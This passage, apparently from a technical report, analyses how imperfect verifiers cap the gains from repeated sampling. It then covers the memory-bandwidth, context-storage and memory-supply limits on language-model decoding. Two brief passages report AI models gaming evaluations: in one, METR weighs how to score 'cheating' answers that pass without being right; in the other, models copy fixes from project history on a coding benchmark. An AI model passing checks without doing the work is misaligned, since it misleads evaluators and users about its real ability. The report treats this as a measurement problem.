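The figures given so far for repeated attempts are for a perfect checker. In most work, the verifier, meaning whatever picks or accepts an answer, is imperfect. It may be a person, another model acting as a judge, a vote among a model's own answers, or a set of unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. More attempts can make up for a verifier that rejects right answers, but not for one that accepts wrong answers, because it will then accept more wrong answers along with the right ones.

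### The precision ceiling

Suppose each attempt at a problem is right with probability p, independently of the others. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the user keeps the first answer it accepts. An attempt then has a chance pt of being right and accepted, and a chance (1 − p)f of being wrong and accepted. Rejected attempts go in the bin. With unlimited attempts, the chance of ending up with a right answer is therefore the share of accepted answers that are right:

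pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

This is the precision ceiling. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proved that success after N attempts equals the ceiling times 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt. The table uses a fairly good verifier, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Ceiling | Attempts needed to get 95% of the way there |
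|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5 |
| 10% | 67% | 21 |
| 1% | 15% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 58 |

The ceiling is lowest on the hardest problems, where developers most want extra attempts to help. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right (p = 0.01), then after 300 attempts the verifier has accepted about 3 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and the user can't tell them apart.

Written as odds, the ratio of right to wrong answers among those accepted is

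[p/(1 − p)] × (t/f)

The verifier multiplies the odds by t/f, which is 18 here, only once, no matter how many attempts there are. In the production function, attempts are the input that can grow and t/f is the scarce one. To be right 90 percent of the time on a problem with p = 0.01, a developer needs a t/f of at least 9 × 99 = 891. If t is 0.9, the verifier can accept no more than about one in 1,000 wrong answers. If f is zero, the ceiling is 100 percent for any t above zero.

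*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent result by a different method. In the notation used here, unlimited attempts add p(1 − p)(t − f)/s to the success rate of a single attempt. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate therefore adds nothing, even if it accepts only one answer in a million.

The ceiling matters less when there are few attempts. Iyengar also proved that accepting wrong answers lowers the success rate by at most N × f over N attempts, so ten attempts with f = 0.001 lose at most one percentage point. Rejecting right answers is then the bigger problem. In one of Iyengar's tests, a software agent fixed 32.5 percent of faults when it submitted its only attempt unchecked, but only 25.1 percent when a model checked the repair first, because the checker rejected some good repairs and the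 agent had no second attempt.

### A weak model and a strong one on coding tests

If a strong model is right more often on its first try than a weak model is on the answers its verifier accepts, no number of attempts lets the weak model catch up. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) stated this condition in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* and looked for cases of it in two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few unit tests, and other researchers had already written far more thorough ones. Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 solutions per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and the thorough tests to check which accepted solutions were correct.

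One task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote one that also dropped everything after the decimal point. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the function passed.

On both sets, the weaker a model was, the larger the share of its passing solutions that were wrong. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o even with an infinite budget. Stroebl and colleagues' figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B show why. The model solves 87 percent of attempts on the 58 percent of HumanEval tasks they class as easy for it, and 13 percent on the rest, which they class as hard. The tests accept every right solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the formula, the ceiling is 96 percent on the easy tasks and 37 percent on the hard ones. Overall, more attempts can raise the model's score from 56 percent to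 at most 72 percent, so it can't match any model that gets more than 72 percent right on its first attempt.

A wrong program that passes its tests can also do damage, so the team applied a penalty for each one. When the penalty was four times the reward for a right program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models compared, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. This is because a model solves the easy tasks within its first few tries, so later attempts go to the hard tasks, where most programs that pass are wrong.

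These models are old, and much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, more than a tenth of the passing solutions were wrong. Better tests would have raised the ceiling, so the result is specific to the models and tests used. The condition is arithmetic and applies to any model and verifier.

Verifier errors also affect training, because reinforcement learning rewards every attempt the verifier accepts, right or wrong. If a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct attempts (t = 0.9) and 5 percent of wrong ones (f = 0.05), about 85 percent of rewarded attempts are wrong on a problem the model solves once in a hundred tries. Stroebl and colleagues expect this to limit how far a weak model can improve by training on its own accepted answers.

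### Votes and judges that make the same mistakes

Iyengar, of Microsoft Research India, studied a wider range of verifiers using existing answers from public releases. The data covered seven sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming, with 26 models, 175 software agents and six kinds of real verifier. For one set of competition programming problems, Iyengar ran 80,403 programs to see which passed the sample tests and which passed all the tests.

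The gap between coverage and majority voting is widest on 128 MATH problems from Brown and colleagues' study. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average problem on 27 percent of attempts, and with many attempts it solves 98 percent of the problems at least once. Choosing its most common answer gets only about 43 percent right, however many attempts are counted. With enough attempts the most common answer stops changing, so 43 percent is roughly the share of problems on which the right answer is the most frequent one. On most of the others, the model produces the right answer at least once but produces some wrong answer more often.

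One possible remedy is to have several other models judge the answers, in case one judge is mistaken. Iyengar tested this on MATH-500, using eight language models to judge answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On average, a judge accepted 93 percent of the right answers and 51 percent of the wrong ones. Of the 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently at that average rate, the share would have been about 15 percent. Some wrong answers are convincing, and when one judge accepts them, others are likely to accept them too.

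Whether more judges help depends on how their errors are shared out. Let T_k be the chance that a majority of k judges accepts a right answer, and F_k the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The ceiling can be written as

1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (F_k/T_k)]

Only the ratio F_k/T_k depends on the judges. Going from one judge to k therefore lowers the ceiling if and only if

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1

or, in words, if voting increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones.

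Iyengar gives an example with p = 0.4. Of the wrong answers, 60 percent are convincing, and each judge accepts them with probability 0.75. The other 40 percent are clumsy, and each judge accepts them with probability 0.05. One judge therefore accepts a wrong answer with probability 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.47. As for the right answers, every judge accepts 90 percent of them and every judge rejects the remaining 10 percent, so T is 0.9 for any number of judges. The ceiling with one judge is

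(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.47) = 0.561

In a huge panel, three-quarters of the judges vote for each convincing wrong answer, so the majority accepts every one of these and rejects every clumsy one. F rises to 0.6 and the ceiling falls to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.36) = 0.500. The same calculation gives the ceilings for panel sizes in between.

| Judges | Wrong answers accepted | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
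| 1 | 47% | 0.561 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.541 |
| 9 | 57% | 0.513 |
| Unlimited | 60% | 0.500 |

The panel is very good at rejecting clumsy answers, but a single judge already caught nearly all of those. A rise in F doesn't lower the ceiling if T rises by a larger proportion. For example, if every judge accepted each right answer with probability 0.6, a large panel would accept all of them. T would rise from 0.6 to 1, and the ceiling would rise from 0.460 to 0.526.

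With real judges, the effect of adding more depended on the questions. On MATH-500, going from one judge to nine multiplied the acceptance rate for wrong answers by 1.052 and for right answers by 1.026. The ceiling on success fell for 61 percent of the problems, but actual success hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than one judge did and 7 percent more right ones. With 64 attempts per question, success rose by 4.8 percentage points. Nobody could have predicted which set would benefit, and Iyengar recommends measuring the verifier on a small sample with known answers before deciding how to allocate the compute.

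### Picking the answer with the highest score

Many systems use a scorer, often a model trained to predict how good an answer is, instead of a yes-or-no verifier. They submit the highest-scoring attempt. The precision ceiling doesn't apply to them in the same form. As attempts accumulate, the highest score moves toward the top of the scale, so in the long run accuracy depends only on the share of answers at the very top that are right.

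Suppose a hypothetical scorer gives marks from 0 to 10 on a problem with p = 0.1. If 20 percent of right answers and 1 percent of wrong ones get a 10, success approaches 0.02/(0.02 + 0.009), or 69 percent, as attempts increase. If 1 percent of right answers and 3 percent of wrong ones get a 10, it approaches less than 4 percent, which is worse than a single attempt with no scorer. If that scorer is still sound over the rest of its range, success rises over the first few attempts, then falls as the rare wrong answers with top marks start to appear.

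Iyengar found that Weaver, a method that combines many weak judges and scorers into one score, did well on one benchmark and poorly on another. On MATH-500 it reached 86 to 93 percent, depending on the number of attempts, compared with about 81 percent for selection by judges. On GPQA it reached only about 43 percent, below the 46 to 49 percent from asking one judge once.

### Errors in the tests that people rely on

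Verifier errors also affect the benchmarks the field uses to measure progress. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real bugs from open-source projects and uses each project's unit tests to decide whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The audit found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems it covered, and in 35.5 percent the tests were so narrow that they rejected correct fixes. The auditors had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is surely lower, but even if every other problem were sound, about 16 percent of the benchmark would be faulty.

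OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the successor's tasks are broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes the faults to how the tasks were taken from real projects, which left some too strict, some too vague and some misleading. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied the fix from the project's own history. Copied code may well be correct, so the copying makes the benchmark a worse measure of skill but is not a verifier error in the sense used here.

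Narrow tests mostly lower t. On an ordinary problem, a lower t only means that the model needs more attempts. But if a test requires a function name that isn't in the task description, t is close to zero for that problem, and a model will fail it however good it is at repair.

The opposite error, a high f, also makes measurements of the newest models less precise. METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, got a range of results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The estimate depended on how METR scored cheating, meaning answers that passed without being right. Counting these answers as successes raises the estimate and counting them as failures lowers it, but somebody has to find them before making either choice.

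### What raises the ceiling

A formal proof checker comes closest to removing the limit on what more attempts can achieve. For proofs written in Lean, f, the chance of accepting a wrong proof, is practically zero, so more attempts keep helping as long as p, the chance that an attempt is right, is above zero. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what mathematicians intended. If the formal version of a conjecture about positive whole numbers mistakenly allows zero, a program may disprove it using zero, and Lean will accept the disproof. People still have to check the statement, though reading it is far quicker than reading a proof.

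Only some of OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts of October 2026 come with a formal proof. A sceptic can check those by running the proof checker and reading the formal statement. The others need a mathematician who has time to check them. If 400 manuscripts lacked a formal proof and each took a specialist a week to check (both figures are invented), the checking would take one person nearly eight years. A model that writes papers faster wouldn't shorten that time, and translating the manuscripts into Lean for automatic checking can also be a large job.

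Combining imperfect verifiers can work very well if they make different mistakes. Suppose two independent verifiers each have t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, and the developer accepts only what both accept. Then t falls to 0.81, but f falls to 0.0025, and the ceiling at p = 0.01 rises from 15 to 77 percent. A third such verifier raises it to 98 percent. These gains depend on independence. If just 1 percent of wrong answers pass every verifier, f can't go below 0.01, and the ceiling at p = 0.01 is about 50 percent even if every right answer passes. Given what Iyengar found about judges, it would be rash to assume that several language models are independent. A unit test and a human reader are probably closer to independent.

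A developer can also save a reliable but expensive check for the answers that need it. With the reliable check alone and p = 0.01, finding one right answer takes 100 checks on average. If the verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 filters the answers first, 15 percent of those that pass are right, so finding one takes an average of only 6.5 reliable checks, though it takes 111 attempts instead of 100. An imperfect verifier with a low ceiling is therefore still useful when a reliable check follows it, because compute then replaces some of the scarce input.

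Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, extend this with two thresholds on the cheap verifier's score. Their method accepts answers above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends those in between to the expensive check. It also sends a few confident cases at random, because otherwise it could not detect when the cheap verifier starts accepting wrong answers. The method uses the results of the expensive checks to adjust the thresholds until the two error rates settle near the user's targets.

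On small Sudoku puzzles, which a model filled in one digit at a time, checking every step with the strong verifier solved 44.2 percent and took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The two-threshold method solved 43.1 percent with 2.87 strong checks, 46 percent fewer. The weak verifier alone solved 33.6 percent. The saving, like the ceiling, is lowest where the problems are hardest. On the hardest MATH problems, Kiyani and colleagues saved fewer checks and lost more accuracy, solving 60 percent with 2 strong checks per problem compared with 63.5 percent with 2.8. The weak verifier's scores there were seldom close to 0 or 1, so more of the answers were doubtful.

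### When the check takes a year, or is a matter of taste

A firm could generate a thousand plans for a new product in a morning, but it won't know whether a plan was any good until after a year of sales. It has to choose before then, so it needs a stand-in for the real check, such as a model's rating or a manager's opinion. The formula still applies to the stand-in, but the firm doesn't know t or f. To tell an f of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent, it would have to carry out about a thousand plans that turn out to be bad.

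The error rates also go out of date. Iyengar recommends measuring a verifier again whenever the model producing the answers changes. If results take a year to come in and the firm changes models twice a year, its measurements always apply to a model it no longer uses. Results are slow to some degree in much valuable work, including hiring, research strategy, legal drafting and the design of software that others will maintain for years. The coding tests in the Princeton study checked only whether a program gave the right output. When Stroebl and colleagues also looked at naming, comments and line length, programs that had passed by luck did worse on these too.

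In matters of taste, there may be no right answer apart from what a given person thinks. Suppose a reader would like one draft in ten, and a judge model trained on other people's ratings accepts 60 percent of the drafts she would like and 20 percent of those she wouldn't. However many drafts are generated, she has a 25 percent chance of liking one that the judge accepts. The judge is still useful, because she now has to read four drafts on average to find one she likes instead of ten, but she has to do that reading herself. A better judge would need to know more about her, and some of that information may not be recorded in any data.

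### Do verifiers improve as fast as the models they check?

If a new model has better odds of being right but its wrong answers also pass the verifier more often, the odds formula implies that the ceiling rises only if the first change is larger than the second.

Both changes happen. With the original HumanEval tests as the verifier, Iyengar found that f was 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31 percent for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, f rose almost in step with ability. This is compatible with the finding by Stroebl's team that weaker models' passing programs are wrong more often, because Iyengar measured the share of wrong answers that the tests accept, while Stroebl's team measured the share of accepted answers that are wrong. A weak model makes many crude mistakes, nearly all of which the tests catch, while a strong model makes few mistakes, which tend to be subtle. If p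 rises from 10 to 87 percent (invented figures) while f rises from 1.5 to 31 percent, and the tests accept every right answer, the ceiling still rises from 88 to 96 percent.

So a fixed set of tests filters out wrong answers less well as models improve. On these easy tasks, the models' improvement more than made up for this, but it wouldn't on a problem where p stays low. Scorers have an advantage over tests because a developer can move the pass mark. With a fixed mark, 16 of 19 scorers passed a larger share of wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the mark for each model so that 90 percent of its right answers passed, the difference disappeared.

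Model judges should improve along with other models, since they are the same kind of system, and the eight judges in Iyengar's study are no longer current. It is much less clear that their shared mistakes will decline as fast, and better judges of similar design could still miss the same convincing errors. Human-written tests seem to be falling behind, given that OpenAI recommended and then withdrew SWE-Bench Pro within half a year. This is partly because, once models can solve nearly every sound problem in a set, most of the remaining failures come from faults in the tests.

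Logic doesn't require f to be above zero for tasks in general, so this floor is mostly method-dependent, and it moves when someone writes a better test or turns a claim into a formal statement. The floor also limits progress early. At f = 0.05, about 60 attempts bring success nearly to its ceiling on any problem, and if compute grows fourfold a year, a developer who has enough compute for one attempt today will have enough for 64 in three years. After that, on a problem with p = 0.01, a thousand times the compute adds almost nothing, and success stays at 15 percent. Cutting f from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would raise it to 65 percent.

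## Can faster arithmetic make up for limited memory?

A chip can do arithmetic at full speed only if the numbers it needs arrive from memory in time. So far, this report has measured compute in floating-point operations, which ignores this limit. When a language model writes an answer for a single user, the numbers arrive too slowly, and a modern chip's arithmetic units can be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

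### Why each token needs every parameter

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together because they are all available at the start. Decoding, the stage that produces the answer, goes one token at a time. The model turns the latest token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by large tables of parameters. After the last layer, the model has a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer.

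In an ordinary model, almost every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token. A processor has room beside its arithmetic units for a fraction of a gigabyte, while 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each take up 140 gigabytes. The parameters therefore sit in separate memory chips next to the processor, which has to read all of them again for every token. This gives a lower bound:

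time per token ≥ bytes read / memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units each second. At 8 terabytes a second, reading the 140 gigabytes needed for each token takes 17.5 milliseconds, so the model can generate at most about 57 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token is 140 billion operations, which takes 0.06 milliseconds on a chip that does 2.25 × 10^15 a second, so even infinitely fast arithmetic could save only that much time per token.

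For a single answer, then, arithmetic and bandwidth cannot replace each other, so their elasticity of substitution is zero. Storing each parameter in fewer bits, or using a sparse model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, lowers the bound in proportion to the bytes saved.

### How users share a read

The bound limits the speed of each answer, but a chip can raise its total output by serving many users at once. Once the processor has read a table of parameters, it can use the table for other users' tokens before reading the next one. With 100 users, the chip still reads 140 gigabytes in 17.5 milliseconds, but it produces 100 tokens in that time. Each user gets 57 tokens a second, and the total is 5,700.

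This works until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Suppose a model has N parameters of b bytes each, and the chip serves B users at once, with P operations and W bytes a second. Reading takes Nb/W seconds and the arithmetic takes 2NB/P. The two are equal when

B = Pb / (2W)

With P = 2.25 × 10^15, b = 2 and W = 8 × 10^12, B is about 280, whatever the size of the model. Total output is then about 16,000 tokens a second. With more than about 280 users, arithmetic becomes the limit, and faster arithmetic helps again.

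Repeated attempts benefit in the same way. A developer can run 200 attempts at one problem in parallel, and if the answers are short, the wait is barely longer than for one. A single chain of reasoning 200 times as long as one attempt would take at least 200 times as long to generate.

### Why long texts bring the memory limit back

While processing a token, each layer also refers back to the earlier tokens. To avoid recomputing everything about them, the software stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token in each layer, known as keys and values. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a review of the field, give the size of this stored context for one user as

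2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2 bytes

where a head is one of several sets of keys and values in a layer. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so each token of context takes up about 328 kilobytes. A context of 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, takes up 42.9 gigabytes.

Users can share the parameters but not their contexts, because each user's text is different. If one user's context takes C bytes, the chip must read Nb + BC bytes at every step. As the number of users grows, the shared part becomes negligible and total output approaches W/C, however fast the arithmetic is.

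| Context per user | Stored context | Most tokens a second for all users together |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Almost none | 16,000 (limited by arithmetic) |
| 4,096 tokens | 1.3 GB | 6,000 |
| 32,768 tokens | 10.7 GB | 750 |
| 131,072 tokens | 42.9 GB | 190 |

With this model and chip, the changeover comes at only about 1,500 tokens of context. Reading that much context takes 0.06 milliseconds, the same time as the arithmetic for the user's next token. If every user's context is longer than that, adding users never makes arithmetic the limit. The table also assumes that the contexts fit in memory, but 32 users with the longest context would need almost 1,400 gigabytes on top of the model's 140.

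Designers have made the stored context much smaller. Llama 2 7B would need 68.7 gigabytes to store 131,072 tokens, while the slightly larger Llama 3 8B needs 17.2 because groups of heads share their keys and values. The Chinese company DeepSeek compresses keys and values together, which Patel and Singh say makes the stored context about ten times smaller than in the original design.

Extra arithmetic can also replace some of the storage. A layer computes its keys and values from the same input, so *XQUANT* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) stores a rounded version of that input and recomputes the keys and values when the model needs them. On Llama 2 7B, this made the stored context up to 7.7 times smaller with very little loss of accuracy. A variant that stores only the differences between one layer's input and the next reached a 12.5-fold reduction.

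For Llama 2 7B, recomputing one earlier token's keys and values takes about 2.1 billion operations. On the example chip, that takes roughly 1 microsecond, about 15 times as long as reading them from memory. With long contexts, the method therefore saves space but not time. Tomar and colleagues acknowledge that it may slow decoding on today's hardware, but expect it to become worthwhile as arithmetic keeps getting faster relative to memory.

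### The fastest possible answer

An operator can overcome the bandwidth limit of one chip by splitting each table of parameters among several chips, which read their shares at the same time. Eight chips cut the read time from 17.5 milliseconds to 2.2. But each chip then has only part of each result, so the chips must exchange and add up their parts several times in every layer.

Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, worked out how far this can go. The team, mostly at Nvidia, built a mathematical model called LIMINAL, in which the time per token is

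the longer of arithmetic time and memory time, plus time for exchanges between chips

LIMINAL describes nearly ideal hardware. Data always arrive at the full memory bandwidth, and software adds no delay. The chips make three exchanges per layer, each lasting 0.2 microseconds in small groups and 1.5 in groups of more than 16. The standard chip in the study moves 4 terabytes a second, and parameters take one byte each. With a context of about 4,000 tokens, the most that one user could get is:

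| Chips | Combined bandwidth | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 TB/s | 486 tokens/s | 86 tokens/s |
| 32 | 128 TB/s | 1,200 tokens/s | 290 tokens/s |
| 128 | 512 TB/s | 2,100 tokens/s | 776 tokens/s |

Going from 8 to 128 chips makes the smaller model only about four times as fast. Its 80 layers need 240 exchanges per token. On 128 chips, these take 0.36 milliseconds, about three-quarters of the total time. At that exchange speed, even unlimited bandwidth would allow at most about 2,800 tokens a second.

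Serving one user at high speed also wastes power. With 128 chips and the smaller model, adding users lowers each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second but produces nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt.

Another option is to keep all the parameters in memory on the processor itself, which is much faster. Davies and colleagues' version of such a chip moves 117 terabytes a second but holds only 512 megabytes, so the 140-gigabyte model would need more than 270 of them. They also considered a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, which holds 11 gigabytes, so the model would need 13. At modest speeds, both designs were nearly ten times less cost-effective than chips with separate memory. Cerebras and Groq built processors this way, but according to Ma and Patterson's *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), language models soon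 outgrew the on-chip memory and both companies had to add external memory.

Davies and colleagues estimate that faster memory expected in the near future would allow 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second for one user, even with long contexts. They conclude that reaching 10,000 tokens a second would require changes to the models themselves, such as fewer parameters, less context or a way to produce several tokens at once.

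### How close real chips come

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, compared the bound with measured decoding times for one user, on four Nvidia chips and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B with a context of 2,048 tokens:

| Chip | Bandwidth | Bound | Measured time per token | Bound as share of measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
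| L4 | 300 GB/s | 51.2 ms | 63.2 ms | 81% |
| L40S | 864 GB/s | 17.8 ms | 24.6 ms | 72% |
| A100 | 2,039 GB/s | 7.5 ms | 24.2 ms | 31% |
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 4.6 ms | 17.0 ms | 27% |

No chip beat the bound, and only the slower chips came close to it. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but was less than four times as fast.

Chen's explanation is the delay in starting each program. One decoding step consists of roughly 280 small programs, which the computer's main processor launches one by one. Each program runs long enough on the L4 to hide the delay, but the H100 finishes them so quickly that it is often idle until the next launch.

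To test this, Chen recorded the sequence of programs once and had the chip replay it without launching each program separately. Over ten fresh sessions on the H100, the average time fell from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, an increase in speed of about 25 percent. On the L4, the speed rose by only 3 percent, as expected under this explanation.

Chen's figures only partly support the conclusion that launch delays are what limit the H100. Replaying removed 3 milliseconds from a gap of about 10, so about 70 percent of the gap has another cause. The programs may be too short for memory traffic to reach full speed. Chen couldn't check this directly because the cloud service blocked the tool that measures how well each program uses the memory. If short programs are the problem, larger models should come closer to the bound.

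These results also depend on the software. They show that more bandwidth alone may increase speed much less than the bound implies, but better software could make up much of the difference on existing chips.

### Guessing several tokens at once

A model can process many tokens together if it already has them, as it does with a prompt. To use this to speed up decoding, operators can have a small model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them all in one pass, reading its parameters only once. The software keeps the predicted tokens before the first one that differs from the large model's output, and replaces that one with the large model's token. The resulting text is the same as the large model would have produced alone.

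Suppose the small model guesses four tokens and each guess is right with probability a, as long as the ones before it were right. If all four are right, the large model's pass also yields a fifth token. The average number of tokens per pass is

1 + a + a^2 + a^3 + a^4

which is 3.36 if a = 0.8. A small model with 1 billion parameters needs at least 0.25 milliseconds per guess on the example chip, so a full round takes 18.5 milliseconds instead of 17.5. The speed rises from 57 to about 180 tokens a second.

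This lets arithmetic replace bandwidth up to a point. Even if guesses were unlimited and took no time or arithmetic to produce, the sum would only approach 1/(1 − a), which is 5 for a = 0.8. Only better guesses can raise this limit. The large model also does the arithmetic for five tokens to gain 3.36, so it uses about 50 percent more arithmetic per token. A busy chip may have no arithmetic to spare. Checking five tokens for each user brings the chip to its arithmetic limit at about 56 users instead of 280.

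### How many parameters a body of facts needs

Memory also limits how many facts a model can learn. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on artificial collections of facts, so they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. The models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter, even when each parameter took up 8 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter by Morris and colleagues (2025).

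These figures can be used to calculate the minimum model size for a body of facts. Suppose a model has to store the date of birth of each of 8 billion people. If the dates are spread evenly over a century, each is one of about 36,500 possibilities and takes 15.2 bits. The names come with the questions, so the model doesn't have to store them. The dates take 121 billion bits in total, so the model needs at least 61 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or 34 billion at 3.6.

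Part of this floor is logical and applies to any method. Storing 121 billion bits takes 15 gigabytes, and arithmetic can't regenerate dates that follow no rule. The rest depends on the method. A model that holds those bits in 61 billion one-byte parameters needs 61 gigabytes, four times the logical minimum.

There is little sign so far that developers are closing that gap. Li asked models up to 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, and compared 100 openly available models released at different times. Adjusted for model size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge had improved as fast as reasoning ability at a given size, the rise would have been about ten times as large. This is one researcher's preprint, and the scores also depend on what developers chose to train on, but the difference is too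 large to dismiss.

A developer can avoid most of the slowdown by keeping the facts outside the model. The 15 gigabytes of dates fit easily on an ordinary disk, where a program can look up the one it needs. If the model stores the dates instead, reading the 61 billion one-byte parameters at 8 terabytes a second adds 7.6 milliseconds to every token, even when the question has nothing to do with birthdays. The storage floor therefore applies to total storage, and only developers who want a model to recall everything unaided have to meet it with fast memory.

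### Arithmetic is outrunning memory

Ma and Patterson, both at Google, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 (55 percent a year), while bandwidth rose 17-fold (33 percent a year). If both rates continued, arithmetic would take about 17 years to gain the factor of 15, relative to bandwidth, that Tomar and colleagues' method needs to break even on the example chip.

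Memory capacity has also fallen behind arithmetic speed. *FengHuang*, a Microsoft study (Li, Qu et al., 2025), found that arithmetic speed per gigabyte of memory rose about 34-fold between Nvidia's V100 and GB200 chips. But over roughly the same period, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, the arithmetic models need per token fell about tenfold relative to the memory they take up.

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. By Ma and Patterson's figures, a stack of the 2013 generation held up to 4 gibibytes and moved 128 gigabytes a second, while a 2026 stack holds 64 gibibytes and moves 2,048 gigabytes a second. Capacity and bandwidth both grew 16-fold, so reading a full stack still takes 34 milliseconds. A model that fills the memory of its chips and reads all its parameters for each token therefore still can't exceed about 30 tokens a second. Adding chips just to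 hold a larger model doesn't raise this limit. An operator can go faster only by spreading the model over more memory than it needs.

New kinds of memory could change that ratio. Ma and Patterson describe stacks of flash memory that would hold about ten times as much at the same bandwidth. This would ease the shortage of space, but reading a full 512-gigabyte stack would take 0.3 seconds, and flash wears out too quickly to hold contexts that change with every token. Stacking memory directly on the processor improves speed rather than capacity. In LIMINAL, such a chip has 36 gigabytes and moves 30 terabytes a second, so it reads its whole memory in 1.2 milliseconds. The stack is hard to cool because it has less surface through which heat can escape.

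### The memory shortage

Memory supply is now also a problem. The price per gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory rose 35 percent between 2023 and 2025, while that of ordinary memory fell by about half. In 2026 ordinary memory became scarce too, partly because manufacturers gave priority to AI. The contract price of a common 2-gigabyte memory chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar* (2026).

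Samsung has already allocated all the HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, that it will make in 2027, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). The company expects the shortage to worsen that year and last into 2028. One reason is that the next generations of memory need larger chips with more layers, which take up more manufacturing capacity. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 because manufacturing is difficult and factories take years to build, according to TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* (2026).

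Both companies profit from high prices, so they have an interest in predicting scarcity. The International Energy Agency, which doesn't sell memory, expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027, according to Patel and Singh. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Howell (2026) also points to the risk of later overcapacity, which would lower prices.

According to CNews, demand for high-bandwidth memory is about twice the supply. That is a slack of one half in the timing rule, so memory is already limiting how many AI chips manufacturers can build. This limit comes from factories and prices, and could ease quickly if spending on AI slowed.

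The limit on how fast a model can generate a single answer also applies today, but slower spending would not relax it. If bandwidth per chip keeps growing by 33 percent a year, the example model will take about eight years to go from 57 to 570 tokens a second on one chip. An operator who wants that speed sooner can split the model over more chips or use a smaller model.

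## Can more machines make up for steps that must follow one another?

Splitting a model over 16 times as many chips made it only about four times as fast in the LIMINAL calculations, because the chips had to stop and exchange results in every layer. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, described the general limit in 1967. If a share s of a job has to run in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among n machines, the job runs

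1 / [s + (1 − s)/n]

times as fast as on one machine. With s at 5 percent, 20 machines make the job 10 times as fast, 100 make it 17 times as fast, and no number makes it more than 20 times as fast. If the job takes 20 hours on one machine, one of those hours is sequential, and extra machines can't shorten it.

The law applies to speeding up a job of fixed size. Often the job grows while the sequential part stays the same. If an hour of preparation comes before 1,900 hours of work that can be divided perfectly among machines, the maximum speedup is 1,901 times instead of 20. So extra machines can greatly increase the work done in a day and still not help someone waiting for one particular result.

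### Problems with no known shortcut

It is hard to tell by looking whether a job is sequential. Half a million machines can add up a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. The job seems sequential because, when one machine keeps a running total, each total depends on the one before. Computer scientists call a problem efficiently parallel if it can be solved in a number of rounds that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of its size, with a number of machines that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size.

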